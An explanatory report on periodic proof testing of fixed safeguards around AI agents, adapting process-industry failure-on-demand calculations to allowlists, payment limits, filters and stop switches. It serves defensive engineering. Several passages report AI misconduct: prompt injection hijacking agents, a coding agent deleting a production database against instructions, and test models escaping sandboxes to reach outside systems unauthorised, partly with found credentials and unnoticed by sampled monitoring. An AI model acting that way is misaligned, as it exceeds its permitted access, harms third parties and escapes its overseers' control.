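# Periodic proof testing of the fixed safeguards around deployed AI systems

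## What is a proof test, and which safeguards around AI systems can have one?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on its own, such as reading messages, calling other software, placing orders and changing records. AI also steers physical machines such as robot arms and drones. Developers cannot guarantee what a trained model will do with every input, so operators usually put simpler protection around it, such as a rule that stops any payment above a set sum. A rule like that does not learn, and it may not be triggered for months. In that time it can break without anyone noticing.

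Engineers in chemical plants and on oil platforms have dealt with this problem for decades by testing their protective equipment on a schedule. They call such a test a proof test. The definitions and failure counts in this section come from those industries, and the descriptions of safeguards around software agents come mostly from design guides and prototypes for AI systems. There is little direct experience of applying proof tests to AI safeguards.

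### Fixed safeguards

A fixed safeguard is a protective layer around an AI system whose behaviour comes from rules, configuration or hardware rather than training. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) explain that an agent can't rely on its model's judgement alone, because instructions hidden in an email or a web page can hijack the model's planning (prompt injection). They therefore add deterministic controls, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input. They also note that these controls don't account for context and can restrict a versatile agent too much.

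For software agents, the most basic kind is the network allowlist, a list of the addresses that the agent may contact. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) would let an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce reach only the customer database and Salesforce, whatever an injected instruction tells it to do. Tool permissions similarly limit which actions an agent may take. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) sorts agents into five tiers, from one that can read files but has no command shell up to one with unrestricted tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) moved the permission check into a proxy, a relay that handles every tool call, and unauthorised calls fell to zero. Models that only had the same kind of list in their instructions did not follow it reliably. The proxy result comes from a prototype in a controlled setting, and it assumes that nobody has stolen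 the signing key or tampered with the register of tools.

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) demonstrates a spending limit and a pattern filter together in an agent that handles refunds for a shop. The agent runs its scripts in a container with no network connection, a filter blocks text formatted like a card number, and another rule rejects any update to the orders table that does not contain the sample order's price of 149 dollars. The last common kind of safeguard is the stop switch, which halts the agent by ending its processes or withdrawing its credentials.

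The idea is much older for machines. Speed and force limits keep a robot arm from moving too fast or pressing too hard near people. A geofence confines a drone or vehicle to a mapped area. A dose cap limits how much an infusion pump will deliver, whatever the dosing software requests. A fallback controller is a simple program that takes over when the AI controller fails or leaves its safe range. The scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, includes non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI system controls.

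In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, some of them fixed safeguards, and found that fifteen rest on commercial technology in production today. These ratings measure availability, so a proof test is needed to determine whether a particular company's allowlist still blocks anything.

Learned classifiers, such as a model trained to spot hateful text, are different because developers retrain them, so last month's test result may not apply to the current version. Even a working classifier also gets some cases wrong, so a single wrong answer does not show that it has broken.

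Instructions to the model do not count as fixed safeguards either, because a test of one would be a test of the model. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls them "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames them for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. No control outside the model blocked the deletion.

### An invented purchasing agent

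Take a company, invented for illustration, that lets an AI agent buy its workshop supplies. The agent reads the stock figures, asks suppliers for quotes and places some two hundred orders a week. It works behind four fixed safeguards:

- a network allowlist with the addresses of twelve suppliers and the company's own order system;
- a payment limit of 5,000 euros per order;
- a filter that blocks account numbers in outgoing text;
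- a stop switch that withdraws the agent's credentials and ends its running tasks.

On an ordinary day the agent buys drill bits from a known supplier for 80 euros. None of the four safeguards has to stop anything, so the day would look the same if all four had failed.

### The proof test

IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in the process industry, defines a proof test as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures". The full definition, quoted in Green and Bell (2017), *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, adds that any necessary repair should restore the system to "as new" or as near to that as is practical, so a test is incomplete if nobody acts on the failures it finds.

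The classic example of equipment that needs a proof test is the emergency shutdown valve on the pipe between an offshore platform and a gas pipeline. The valve normally stays open, but in an emergency it has to close so that gas from the pipeline cannot feed a fire on the platform. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Improving safety shutdown valve reliability* notes that shutdown systems in general can go years without being needed. Meanwhile, salt and rust collect. A valve that has seized open passes gas as well as a working one, so production figures don't show the fault. To find it, someone has to command the valve to close, then check whether it closes, how long it takes and whether it leaks.

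Proof testing is worth the trouble because it can find failures before a safeguard is needed. Goff (2016), in *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves*, surveyed operators about failures of these valves in British waters. The most frequent immediate cause was corrosion (24 incidents), followed by seizure or sticking (23). About two thirds of the failures were found during testing. In roughly the other third, the valve failed when it was needed. These are shares of reported failures, so they do not give the chance that a valve fails when needed. Goff counts 68 failures in an estimated 5,500 tests, a rate of about 1.2%, compared with an average of 2.0% in the Norwegian sector from 2002 to 2013. The British figure is probably too low, because reporting was patchy and not every operator answered the survey.

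To proof-test the purchasing agent's allowlist, the tester tries to reach an unlisted address from where the agent runs. The tester checks the payment limit with an order for 5,001 euros, checks the filter with a message containing a dummy account number, and checks the stop switch by actually stopping the agent. Each of these safeguards can have a proof test because the tester knows the right response beforehand and can trigger it without causing the harm the safeguard exists to prevent.

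Not all protective equipment meets that condition. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator, mentions explosion-smothering powder canisters, which a test would use up. Software rarely has this problem. Of the agent's four layers, the stop switch comes closest to having it, because a full test interrupts the work.

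### Demands and silent failures

A demand is an occasion when the safeguard has to act, not just run. The company's allowlist may check thousands of connections a day, but a demand arises only when the agent tries an address not on the list, which might happen twice a year or never.

A silent failure, which safety engineers call a dangerous undetected failure, leaves the safeguard unable to act and gives no sign. Many other failures are easy to notice. If the payment service rejects every order, the workshop runs out of drill bits and someone phones. Software engineers call a safeguard fail-closed if, like this one, it blocks everything when it has an error. A fail-open safeguard lets everything through when it has an error, so nobody complains. HSE's *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* (2010) reports the mechanical equivalent, a spring-return valve that failed in the open position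 and left a platform without its primary means of isolation.

The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safeguard does not act when it is needed. A PFD of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands. For safeguards that rarely have to act, the process industry sorts PFD into four bands. Green and Bell give the loosest as 0.1 to 0.01 and the strictest as 0.0001 to 0.00001. These figures are averages over time. The probability is close to zero just after a thorough test and any repair, then rises because, as HSE explains, an undetected failure becomes more likely as time passes without a test. The average therefore depends on the test interval, T, which is the time between two proof tests of the same safeguard. Under the standard assumptions, doubling T roughly doubles the average PFD.

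PFD suits a safeguard that rarely has to act, which in IEC 61511 means no more than once a year. It doesn't suit one that has to act all the time, such as a force limit on a robot arm that presses against parts all day. A demand would follow a failure of that limit almost at once, before any scheduled test could find the failure, so engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. How often a safeguard has to act can also change. Suppose the company switches to a new model that proposes an order above 5,000 euros every morning. If the payment limit failed, the company would now find out within a day, but only through a payment that the limit should have blocked.

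A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or chance, and its rate can be estimated from a large enough population of devices. In a worked example by Green and Bell, 750 devices over ten years produce 14 dangerous failures, or about one per 536 device-years. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, code or configuration. It recurs whenever the same conditions do, and only a change to the design or the procedure removes it. According to ISO/IEC, functional safety concentrated on random hardware failures until software began to take over safety functions, then shifted its emphasis to systematic ones. The purchasing agent's safeguards are all software, so their failures are almost all systematic.

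The refund agent's card-number filter uses a pattern, printed by Saboo and Dong, that matches sixteen digits in groups of four. This is demonstration code, and a production filter would presumably be better. American Express numbers have fifteen digits, so they would get through this filter from the first day, and a monthly test with a sixteen-digit number would never reveal the flaw. Engineers describe this limitation using test coverage, which is the share of silent failures that a given proof test would reveal. Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems* defines it as the rate of dangerous undetected failures that the test reveals divided by the rate of all dangerous undetected failures.

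### Acceptance tests, monitoring and red teaming

Operators of AI systems already check them in several ways, so a proof test is worth running only if it finds something the other checks miss. Suppose the company launches its agent in January. On 10 March, an engineer tracing a connection fault switches the allowlist off for what should be an hour, then forgets to switch it back on. Safety engineers call this kind of deliberate, temporary disabling a bypass.

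The company ran acceptance tests in January, before the launch, and the allowlist passed because it worked then. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, calls for such evaluations before deployment or a material change, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats deployment as a stage with criteria for release and update. An acceptance test can reveal that a safeguard never worked, but nothing triggers a new one in March because no change has been recorded. The automated tests that Saboo and Dong recommend also count as acceptance tests, since a development pipeline typically runs them when someone changes the software. Their four tests also call the checking function directly, so all four would still pass if live traffic no longer went through it.

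Runtime monitoring is the automatic observation of a system while it works, through health checks, logs, alerts and counts of blocked actions. Unlike a test, it runs continuously, and the share of dangerous failures it reveals is called its diagnostic coverage. In April the company's dashboard shows that the network gateway is up and has blocked nothing. It showed the same in February, when the allowlist worked and the agent had no reason to go outside it. A monitor that compares the live configuration with the approved one would have caught this bypass within minutes, but only if someone had thought of that kind of failure beforehand. *Proof test*, a glossary entry from the functional-safety firm exida, defines the proof test by the failures that automatic diagnostics do not detect.

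Red teaming is a search for new attacks, and it can reveal harm that gets past safeguards that are working correctly. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gives an example, in which a rule-based monitor checked the actions of agents under attack. With a small open model, 2 of 156 attacks got through, and with a larger one 12 of 156, all in a single task where the rules allowed the harmful action. The monitor would have passed any proof test, because it did what its configuration prescribed. A red team might well find the company's open network too, if it came between March and the repair. But red teams mainly test the rules themselves, and have no reason to return every quarter to confirm that an old rule still works.

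The company runs its proof tests every three months. On 1 March the forbidden connection failed, as it should, but on 1 June it succeeds. The tester tries it before restarting or cleaning anything, because a restart might reload the approved configuration and hide the fault. Engineers call this an as-found result. Green and Bell want one even for a device that is about to be scrapped, because it shows whether the device would have given protection. The exposure window is the time between the last passed test and the discovery of a failure, in this case three months, during which the system may have run unprotected. With monthly tests, the company would have found the open network on 1 April.

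## How does a fixed safeguard stop working without anyone noticing?

The forgotten bypass of 10 March is one of at least five ways a safeguard can fail silently. Some happen without anyone touching the safeguard. The evidence for these failures is uneven. Three documented cases come from AI software, two from tools in use and one from an AI developer's test environments. The purchasing-agent examples are invented, and the evidence on worn hardware comes from other industries.

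### Someone changes the safeguard

Suppose the workshop needs a lathe that costs 32,000 euros. A manager raises the agent's payment limit to 40,000 euros for the afternoon, the order goes through, and nobody lowers the limit afterward. The agent's usual orders would pass under either limit, so nothing looks different the next day. No alarm sounds, because every component is working as configured and the manager was allowed to make the change.

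An update can do the same by accident, for instance if a new version of the network gateway replaces the company's allowlist with the vendor's default settings. When an outside provider hosts the safeguard, the company may not even know about an update. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a blog post mostly about learned filters, points out that providers release new versions on their own schedule, so the share of blocked requests can change overnight without any change to the customer's code. A hosted pattern filter would have the same problem.

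Expired credentials are harder to spot. To withdraw the purchasing agent's credentials, its stop switch has to log in to the company's identity service with an access token that expires after a year. If the agent's own token expired, orders would stop that morning and someone would renew it. The stop switch uses its token only when somebody presses it, so the company would discover the expiry during an emergency.

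### The safeguard fails open

Many safeguards, such as message filters, run as separate services. The agent's software requests a decision from the filter before it sends a message, but the filter may be slow, overloaded or down. The software then has to handle the message without a timely decision.

According to tianpan.co, programmers often decide by accident whether a safeguard fails open or closed when they write its error handling. If the code catches the error, logs it and carries on, the safeguard is fail-open. If the code treats every answer except an approval as a refusal, it is fail-closed. The post claims that almost no team can say which it has, but cites no survey to support this.

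The purchasing agent's software might give the account-number filter two seconds to check a message. The filter can check an ordinary email in a fraction of a second, but a ninety-page supply contract takes longer than two seconds, so the software logs a timeout and sends the contract unchecked. The filter still passes its health checks and blocks account numbers in short messages, and the only trace of the failure is a log entry that nobody reads.

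A filter can also fail just when it has the most to catch. If the agent malfunctions and starts sending thousands of messages an hour, the extra load may push the filter past its time limit. This is plausible because, according to tianpan.co, teams tend to give their filters much less computing capacity than the model, so the filter saturates first in a traffic spike.

Each timeout lasts only seconds, but the faulty error handling is a systematic failure that has been present since the code was written. If the filter crashes and stays down, the same code leaves the agent without a filter until someone notices.

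A fail-closed safeguard also has drawbacks. The agent can work only while both the model and the safeguard are up. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the pair is available about 99.8% of the time. A post on tianpan.co describes a typical outage in which every user request fails for forty minutes because a safety classifier has timed out, although the model behind it is working. An attacker can also cause blocks. The post cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a learned filter from Meta, reject over 97% of the requests that contained them. A fixed pattern filter should be even easier to trigger, since anyone who knows the pattern can put a matching dummy number in a message that the agent will quote. Staff who lose a morning's work to a fail-closed safeguard every week also have a good reason to bypass it.

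The post therefore recommends deciding deliberately whether each safeguard should fail open or closed, based on the harm a missed block would do and the harm an outage would do, and sending an alert each time a timeout lets something through. For the purchasing agent, the payment limit should clearly fail closed, because a late delivery of drill bits does less harm than an unchecked order. A fail-closed stop switch would halt the agent whenever it lost contact with the switch.

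A missing setting can have the same effect as an incorrect one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes sandbox-runtime, a tool that restricts programs such as coding agents to chosen files and network addresses. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2025-66479* (4 December 2025), the tool did not properly enforce its network block if the policy listed no allowed domains. An administrator who wanted to cut a program off from the network entirely might well have left the list empty. The program would still have been able to connect, and normal work would not have revealed the fault.

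Anthropic fixed the fault in version 0.0.16. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classed it as a "Protection Mechanism Failure" in *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) and rated its severity low, at 1.8 out of 10. Neither entry reports any harm from it. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be a technician who deletes every address from the allowlist before a holiday to keep the agent offline, but instead gives it access to the whole internet.

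### A new path goes around the safeguard

A safeguard can only check what reaches it. The tool proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* stopped every unauthorised call because every call went through it. If someone had connected a tool directly to the agent, the proxy would not have checked calls to it.

Suppose the company enforces its payment limit in its own order system. In May a developer connects the agent to an online marketplace for industrial parts, where the company has an account with a stored payment card. Orders placed there bypass the order system. The order system still rejects any order above 5,000 euros, but the agent can now spend 20,000 euros on the marketplace. The order system's log shows no problem because it doesn't record marketplace orders. The developer has little reason to think of the limit, since adding a shop doesn't feel like changing a safeguard.

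The allowlist has a similar weakness because it governs only connections that leave the company's network. If the agent gains a search tool that runs on the model provider's computers, those searches leave from the provider's network and bypass the company's gateway.

A safeguard may have failed unnoticed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Companies can set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a confidentiality label. In early 2026, Copilot used labelled emails in its answers anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folders, while the rule appeared to keep working for other folders. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) dates the first customer reports to 21 January and Microsoft's advisory, which blamed a "code issue", to 3 February. The fix was still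 rolling out on 10 February.

A writer who covers Microsoft 365 for administrators wrote that article, and his own organisation was affected. He noticed nothing until a reader's comment alerted him, and the fix had reached his organisation by the time he tested the rule. Checking the rule doesn't take long. He labelled a message about a fictitious project as confidential, sent it, and asked Copilot about the project. With the rule working, Copilot found the message but declined to disclose its contents.

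Users probably didn't complain partly because they were mostly seeing summaries of their own writing. In a report carried by Ada Derana, the National Health Service in England, whose support site carried the notice, told the BBC that the content of the emails stayed with the people who had created them and that no patient information had been exposed. The summaries may also have included other people's writing, because sent messages often include the emails they answer, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests.

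It is unclear whether the two folders had ever been covered. Office 365 IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change, and the advisory did not settle this. If an update caused the fault, the case belongs with the altered safeguards above.

### The safeguard stays the same but the model changes

A pattern filter matches text in a particular form, and that form depends partly on the model that writes the text. The purchasing agent's filter might match German account numbers written as the letters DE followed by twenty digits with no spaces, which is how the first model always wrote them. In July the company switches to a newer model, which puts a space after every fourth character to make the numbers easier to read, and the filter no longer matches any of them.

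The filter's configuration still matches the approved one, so a monitor that compares the two finds nothing wrong. The number of blocked messages falls to zero, which would also happen if the new model were better at not revealing account numbers. A manager who has just paid for an upgrade will probably prefer that explanation. tianpan.co recommends alerts for both rises and falls in the block rate, since a fall can mean that a filter has started to miss things. The advice concerns learned filters, but it also applies to pattern filters.

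A change in number format can cause the same trouble. Suppose the old model wrote amounts as 5200.00 and the new one writes 5.200,00, as is usual in Germany. A payment check that takes the dot for a decimal point and stops at the comma will parse this as 5.20 euros and approve the order. The order system, which parses the amount correctly, will then spend 5,200 euros.

Safeguards that don't depend on the model's wording, such as the allowlist and the stop switch, are much less exposed to this. The case for this type of failure comes from reasoning about how filters work, not from a documented incident. However, the reasoning is simple, and the conditions are common because companies often replace their models.

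### Hardware wears out

None of the purchasing agent's safeguards has moving parts. Suppose the company adds one that does, a red button on the workshop wall that lets a mechanic without a computer trigger the stop switch and halt the agent. Pressing the button closes an electrical contact. Over the years, oil mist and dust coat the contact until it no longer conducts. On ordinary days no current flows through it, so a broken button looks the same as a working one. Nobody changed anything, so the records contain no edit or update that might prompt someone to check.

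Engineers can instead wire the button so that current flows all the time and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire then stops the agent immediately, and somebody investigates. This is the hardware version of fail-closed. It reveals many failures but not all of them. For example, a contact can weld itself shut, and then pressing the button interrupts nothing. The spring-return valve in HSE's report similarly stuck open, even though its spring was meant to close it.

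Safeguards on AI-controlled machines could fail in a similar way. If the force sensor on a robot arm drifts with age and reads too low, the arm can press harder than its limit allows, and the software that compares the reading with the limit will not detect the problem. But this is an inference from older equipment. The corroded and seized valves in Goff's survey are well documented, but it is hard to find well-sourced cases of an AI-controlled robot, drone or vehicle running with a fixed safeguard that had silently failed.

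### The open test environments at Anthropic

The most fully documented case comes from the testing of AI models before release. Anthropic measures how well its models can break into computer systems by having them retrieve secret information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. It runs these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, because it wants to know what the model can do without them. This makes the separation between the test network and the internet very important.

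In some environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, that separation was missing. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither knew about. In three incidents, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

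The opening was in different places in different exercises. In one, the model's container had a direct connection to the internet. In another, as Anthropic later reported, the model got online with credentials it found inside the exercise. Someone who only tried to open a web page from the first machine might have missed the second path.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models had not needed to break through a barrier, but the disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own evaluations on 23 July for signs of internet access. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. On 27 July it notified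 Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything either.

The fault was older than it first seemed. The earliest of the three known incidents dated from April, which suggested an age of about three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The environment in that incident also came from Irregular. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further incident of similar severity.

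At least some of the environments had therefore been open for about six months before anyone noticed. They could have been open longer, since neither the July report nor Irregular's own account mentions the isolation ever passing a test. Neither identifies the faulty setting or a date when someone changed it, so the isolation may have stopped working at some point or never worked at all.

The open connection stayed unnoticed partly because the models stayed inside the exercise in nearly all runs. When a model did go outside, there was little chance that anyone would read about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any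 of the six in which a model went outside.

The exercises themselves made things worse. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the models are supposed to carry out attacks, so the logs are full of activity that ordinary monitoring tools flag as suspicious. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Irregular also had a separate precaution fail. It normally checks that the fictional company in an exercise doesn't share its name with a real one, but this time it overlooked a little-known web domain, and some models took the real company for their target. Irregular adds that even a correct check goes out of date, because anyone can register a matching domain later. The purchasing agent's allowlist could go out of date in the same way if one of the twelve suppliers closed down and a stranger bought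 its old web address.

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular acknowledges that the same scenario caused trouble for several of its customers, and ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also operated the environment behind an incident that Meta disclosed. Irregular writes that internet access was unintentional in these cases, but that realistic exercises sometimes need a controlled connection. The unintended access may have come from a setting that was meant for some exercises but was active in others, though neither company has confirmed this.

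On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had lacked explicit boundaries in the prompt, a process for verifying that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. In July it had acknowledged that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used other misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, as well as those in Irregular's environments, although none of the ones in its own sandboxes had led to a compromise of outside systems.

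## How is the test interval calculated?

The purchasing company tests its safeguards every three months, and in the spring this schedule left its network open for almost twelve weeks. Whether that interval is sensible depends mainly on how often a safeguard fails silently and how often demands on it arise. The calculation comes from process plants and nuclear power stations, where engineers apply it to valves, sensors and standby equipment. The figures for the purchasing agent are assumptions that illustrate the calculation, and a software safeguard may not have a failure rate at all.

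### The sawtooth curve

Suppose a tester has just confirmed that the allowlist works. The chance that it is broken is zero at that moment and then grows. If λ (lambda) is the rate of silent failures, the chance that the allowlist has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). While this chance is small, it almost equals λt, so it rises in a nearly straight line and reaches about λT at the next test, where T is the test interval. The test reveals any failure, somebody repairs it, and the chance drops back to zero, so a graph over several intervals has a sawtooth shape.

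A demand can come at any point on this curve. If it is no more likely on one day than on another, the chance that it meets a broken safeguard is the average height of the curve. Each tooth is a triangle of height λT, so

average PFD = λT/2

The 61508 Association, an industry body named after the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, derives this in its guidance *Reliability* (2024) by integrating λt over one interval and dividing by T. Green and Bell explain it more intuitively. A failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests, so the safeguard stays broken for half an interval.

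For simplicity, the formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test finds every failure and takes no time, and that repair is immediate. It also assumes that demands are independent of failures, which is not true of a filter that times out when a malfunctioning agent floods it with messages.

### Safety integrity levels

Green and Bell give the example of a protective function that fails silently 1.6 times per million hours, or about once every 71 years. If it is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average PFD is 0.007. Testing every two years raises that to 0.014, and every ten years to 0.07.

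The step from 0.007 to 0.014 matters because it crosses 0.01, the boundary between the two loosest of the process industry's four PFD bands. Engineers call these bands safety integrity levels (SIL) and number them from SIL 1, the loosest, to SIL 4. A SIL 1 safeguard fails to stop between one in a hundred and one in ten of the accidents it exists to prevent, and each further level is ten times stricter. With the same equipment, the function in the example meets SIL 2 if it is tested every year but only SIL 1 if it is tested every two years. If the plant's risk analysis calls for SIL 2, the longest acceptable interval is about 17 months.

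To qualify for a SIL, a function must have a PFD in the right band and also meet IEC 61511's requirements for systematic failures and for how many hardware faults it must tolerate. A company therefore could not claim SIL 2 for its allowlist based only on a calculated PFD of 0.007.

### The purchasing agent's allowlist

In this example, the allowlist fails silently once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 a year, and the agent tries a forbidden address twice a year. Multiplying the PFD by this demand rate gives the number of unprotected demands a year, which are attempts that get through because the allowlist is broken.

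| Test interval | Average PFD | Corresponding band | One unprotected demand every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.0007 | SIL 3 | 730 years |
| Week | 0.0048 | SIL 2 | 104 years |
| Month | 0.021 | SIL 1 | 24 years |
| Three months | 0.060 | SIL 1 | 8 years |
| Year | 0.21 | none | 2.3 years |

For yearly tests, λT/2 gives 0.25, while the exact average is 0.21. The linear approximation is too high when λT is large because it keeps adding new failures, even though a failed safeguard cannot fail again. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), the simplest case of a formula in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010). With weekly tests, the two results differ by less than half a percent. The approximation also overstates the risk rather than understating it, so engineers can use it without much worry.

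The chance that the safeguard is broken rises between tests, and just before a test it is about twice the average. With yearly tests of the allowlist, it reaches 39% by the last day.

To find the interval for a target PFD, the company can rearrange the formula as T = 2 × PFD/λ. A target of 0.01 requires a test every 15 days, and a target of 0.001 requires one every 1.5 days. *How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019), an article by the functional-safety consultancy Risknowlogy, quotes a clause of IEC 61511 that bases the frequency of a plant's proof tests on the PFD calculation. The article also warns that the result is only as good as the model and reliability data behind it.

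Failure-rate data can be poor even for ordinary hardware. According to The 61508 Association, stress where a component is installed can easily make it fail three times as often as the norm, or a third as often. PFD is proportional to λ, so with the same uncertainty the weekly-tested allowlist's PFD could be anywhere between 0.0016 and 0.014. The range should probably be even wider for software whose λ is assumed.

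### When the test misses some failures

The calculation so far assumes that every test finds every failure. Now suppose the weekly test of the allowlist has a coverage of 80%. For example, it might try one forbidden web address from the agent's main machine and miss a hole that is open only to another type of connection. Suppose also that someone runs a full test once a year that finds every failure.

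The two kinds of failure then follow separate sawtooth curves, one with weekly teeth and one with yearly teeth. Green and Bell add their averages. With C for the coverage, T₁ for the interval between ordinary tests and T₂ for the interval between full tests:

average PFD = C × λT₁/2 + (1 − C) × λT₂/2

For the allowlist, the failures that the weekly test can find contribute 0.004 and the others contribute 0.05. The total is about 0.054, eleven times the figure for a perfect weekly test, and 93% of it comes from the fifth of failures that the weekly test misses.

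Running the same incomplete test daily instead of weekly only lowers the PFD from 0.054 to 0.051. If the company keeps the weekly test and runs the full test every three months, the PFD falls to 0.016. Improving the weekly test so that it finds 95% of failures lowers the PFD to 0.017. A company that is thinking of running a quick automated check every hour would therefore do better to find out which failures the check misses.

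Green and Bell's figures show how missed failures build up in a device with one silent failure per ten million hours and a yearly test. A perfect test holds the average PFD at 0.00044 indefinitely. With 90% coverage and no full test, the average over ten years is 0.00083, almost double. With 50% coverage it is 0.0024, which takes the device from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, use coverages of 70% and 90% for the hypothetical systems on which they compare calculation methods, so 80% is not an unusually pessimistic assumption.

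Partial tests can still be worthwhile. Brissaud and colleagues examined a system of six oxygen sensors that works as long as any two sensors do. Technicians tested the sensors fully once a year and partially every three months. Using 16 failures found by partial tests and 35 found by full tests, Brissaud and colleagues estimated that a partial test reveals 42% of failures. Even so, the partial tests cut the average PFD from 0.0103 to 0.0021, a factor of five.

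Most of that gain came from having six sensors. The system fails only when at least five are broken, so a modest improvement in each sensor improves the system much more. For a single sensor with the same figures, the formula gives a reduction of only about 27%.

Brissaud and colleagues then changed the timing of the partial tests without adding any. The best times were 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 months after the full test, and this schedule lowered the average PFD by about another 10%. Tests are more useful late in the year because several sensors are more likely to be broken at once by then. For a single safeguard, such as the payment limit, even spacing is best.

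### Two layers and their common failures

The company could also add a second layer, such as a firewall on the agent's own machine that enforces the same list of addresses. A forbidden connection now gets out only if both the gateway and the firewall have failed. If their failures are independent and each layer has a failure rate of λ, the chance that both are broken at time t is (λt)². Averaged over one interval, this gives

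average PFD = λ²T²/3

With λ at 0.5 a year and weekly tests, the result is 0.00003, about 156 times better than one layer. Squaring the average for one layer gives λ²T²/4, which is too low when the company tests both layers on the same day, because both are then most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test.

Staggering the tests avoids this. The company could test the gateway on Monday morning and the firewall on Thursday evening, so that one layer has always been tested within the past half week. With the same number of tests, the average falls by 37.5%, to 5λ²T²/24. The 61508 Association notes that plants would very rarely test the sensors of one protective function in rotation like this. For software, staggering would only require changing the schedule.

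These figures are too optimistic because the two layers can fail together. The engineer who switched off the gateway on 10 March to trace a connection fault might well have switched off the firewall too. A faulty script that updates both lists would open both layers at once. Engineers call these common cause failures, and use β (beta) for the share of each layer's failures that also disable the other. Because a common cause failure defeats both layers, it adds a term like the one for a single safeguard, βλT/2.

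Suppose β is 10%, the higher of the two values that Brissaud and Oliveira use for silent failures. Common failures then contribute 0.0005 to the average PFD, and independent failures contribute 0.000025. The common failures contribute about 19 times as much, although they are only a tenth of the failures. The second layer still improves the PFD, but by a factor of about 9.5 instead of 156.

More frequent tests make the imbalance worse, because the independent part shrinks with the square of the interval while the common part shrinks only in proportion to it. Once the company tests weekly, it gains more from making the layers differ, for instance with separate administrators and update scripts, than from adding a third copy of the same firewall. β is hard to estimate for two software layers, but if both read the same configuration file, most of their failures could be common.

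Staggering the tests also shortens common failures. If the tester finds the gateway open on Monday and immediately checks the firewall, a common failure lasts at most half a week instead of a full week. According to the 61508 Association, this follow-up check reduces the effect of common failures by a factor equal to the number of layers. With two layers, the dominant part of the PFD would halve to about 0.00024.

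More layers can also cause more false blocks, since any one of them can stop legitimate work. Plants often install three devices and act when at least two agree. The 61508 Association gives λ²T² for this arrangement with simultaneous tests, three times the figure for two devices where either can act alone. Plants accept the weaker protection partly because one faulty device cannot shut everything down by itself. If staff have begun to bypass a single message filter because it blocks too much, three filters that vote in the same way could replace it.

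By contrast, when a safeguard has several parts that all have to work, their PFDs add up. The purchasing agent's stop switch, for example, needs a working button, a valid access token and a program that ends the running tasks. If each has a PFD of 0.005, the whole switch has a PFD of about 0.015, and even a button that never failed would only bring that down to about 0.01.

### Tests that switch the safeguard off

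The formulas up to this point all favour shorter intervals, but a test can itself leave the system unprotected. Suppose the gateway has to run in a test mode for five minutes and enforces no allowlist during that time, while the agent carries on working. If τ (tau) is the length of the test, the safeguard is out of action for a share τ/T of the time, in addition to the share λT/2 from silent failures. The first share grows as the interval gets shorter and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when

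T = √(2τ/λ)

If each test takes five minutes and λ is 0.5 a year, the best interval is about 2.3 days, which leaves the safeguard unavailable 0.31% of the time. Daily tests would raise that to 0.42%, and weekly tests to 0.53%. Hourly tests would be far too frequent, because the gateway would spend five minutes of every hour in test mode.

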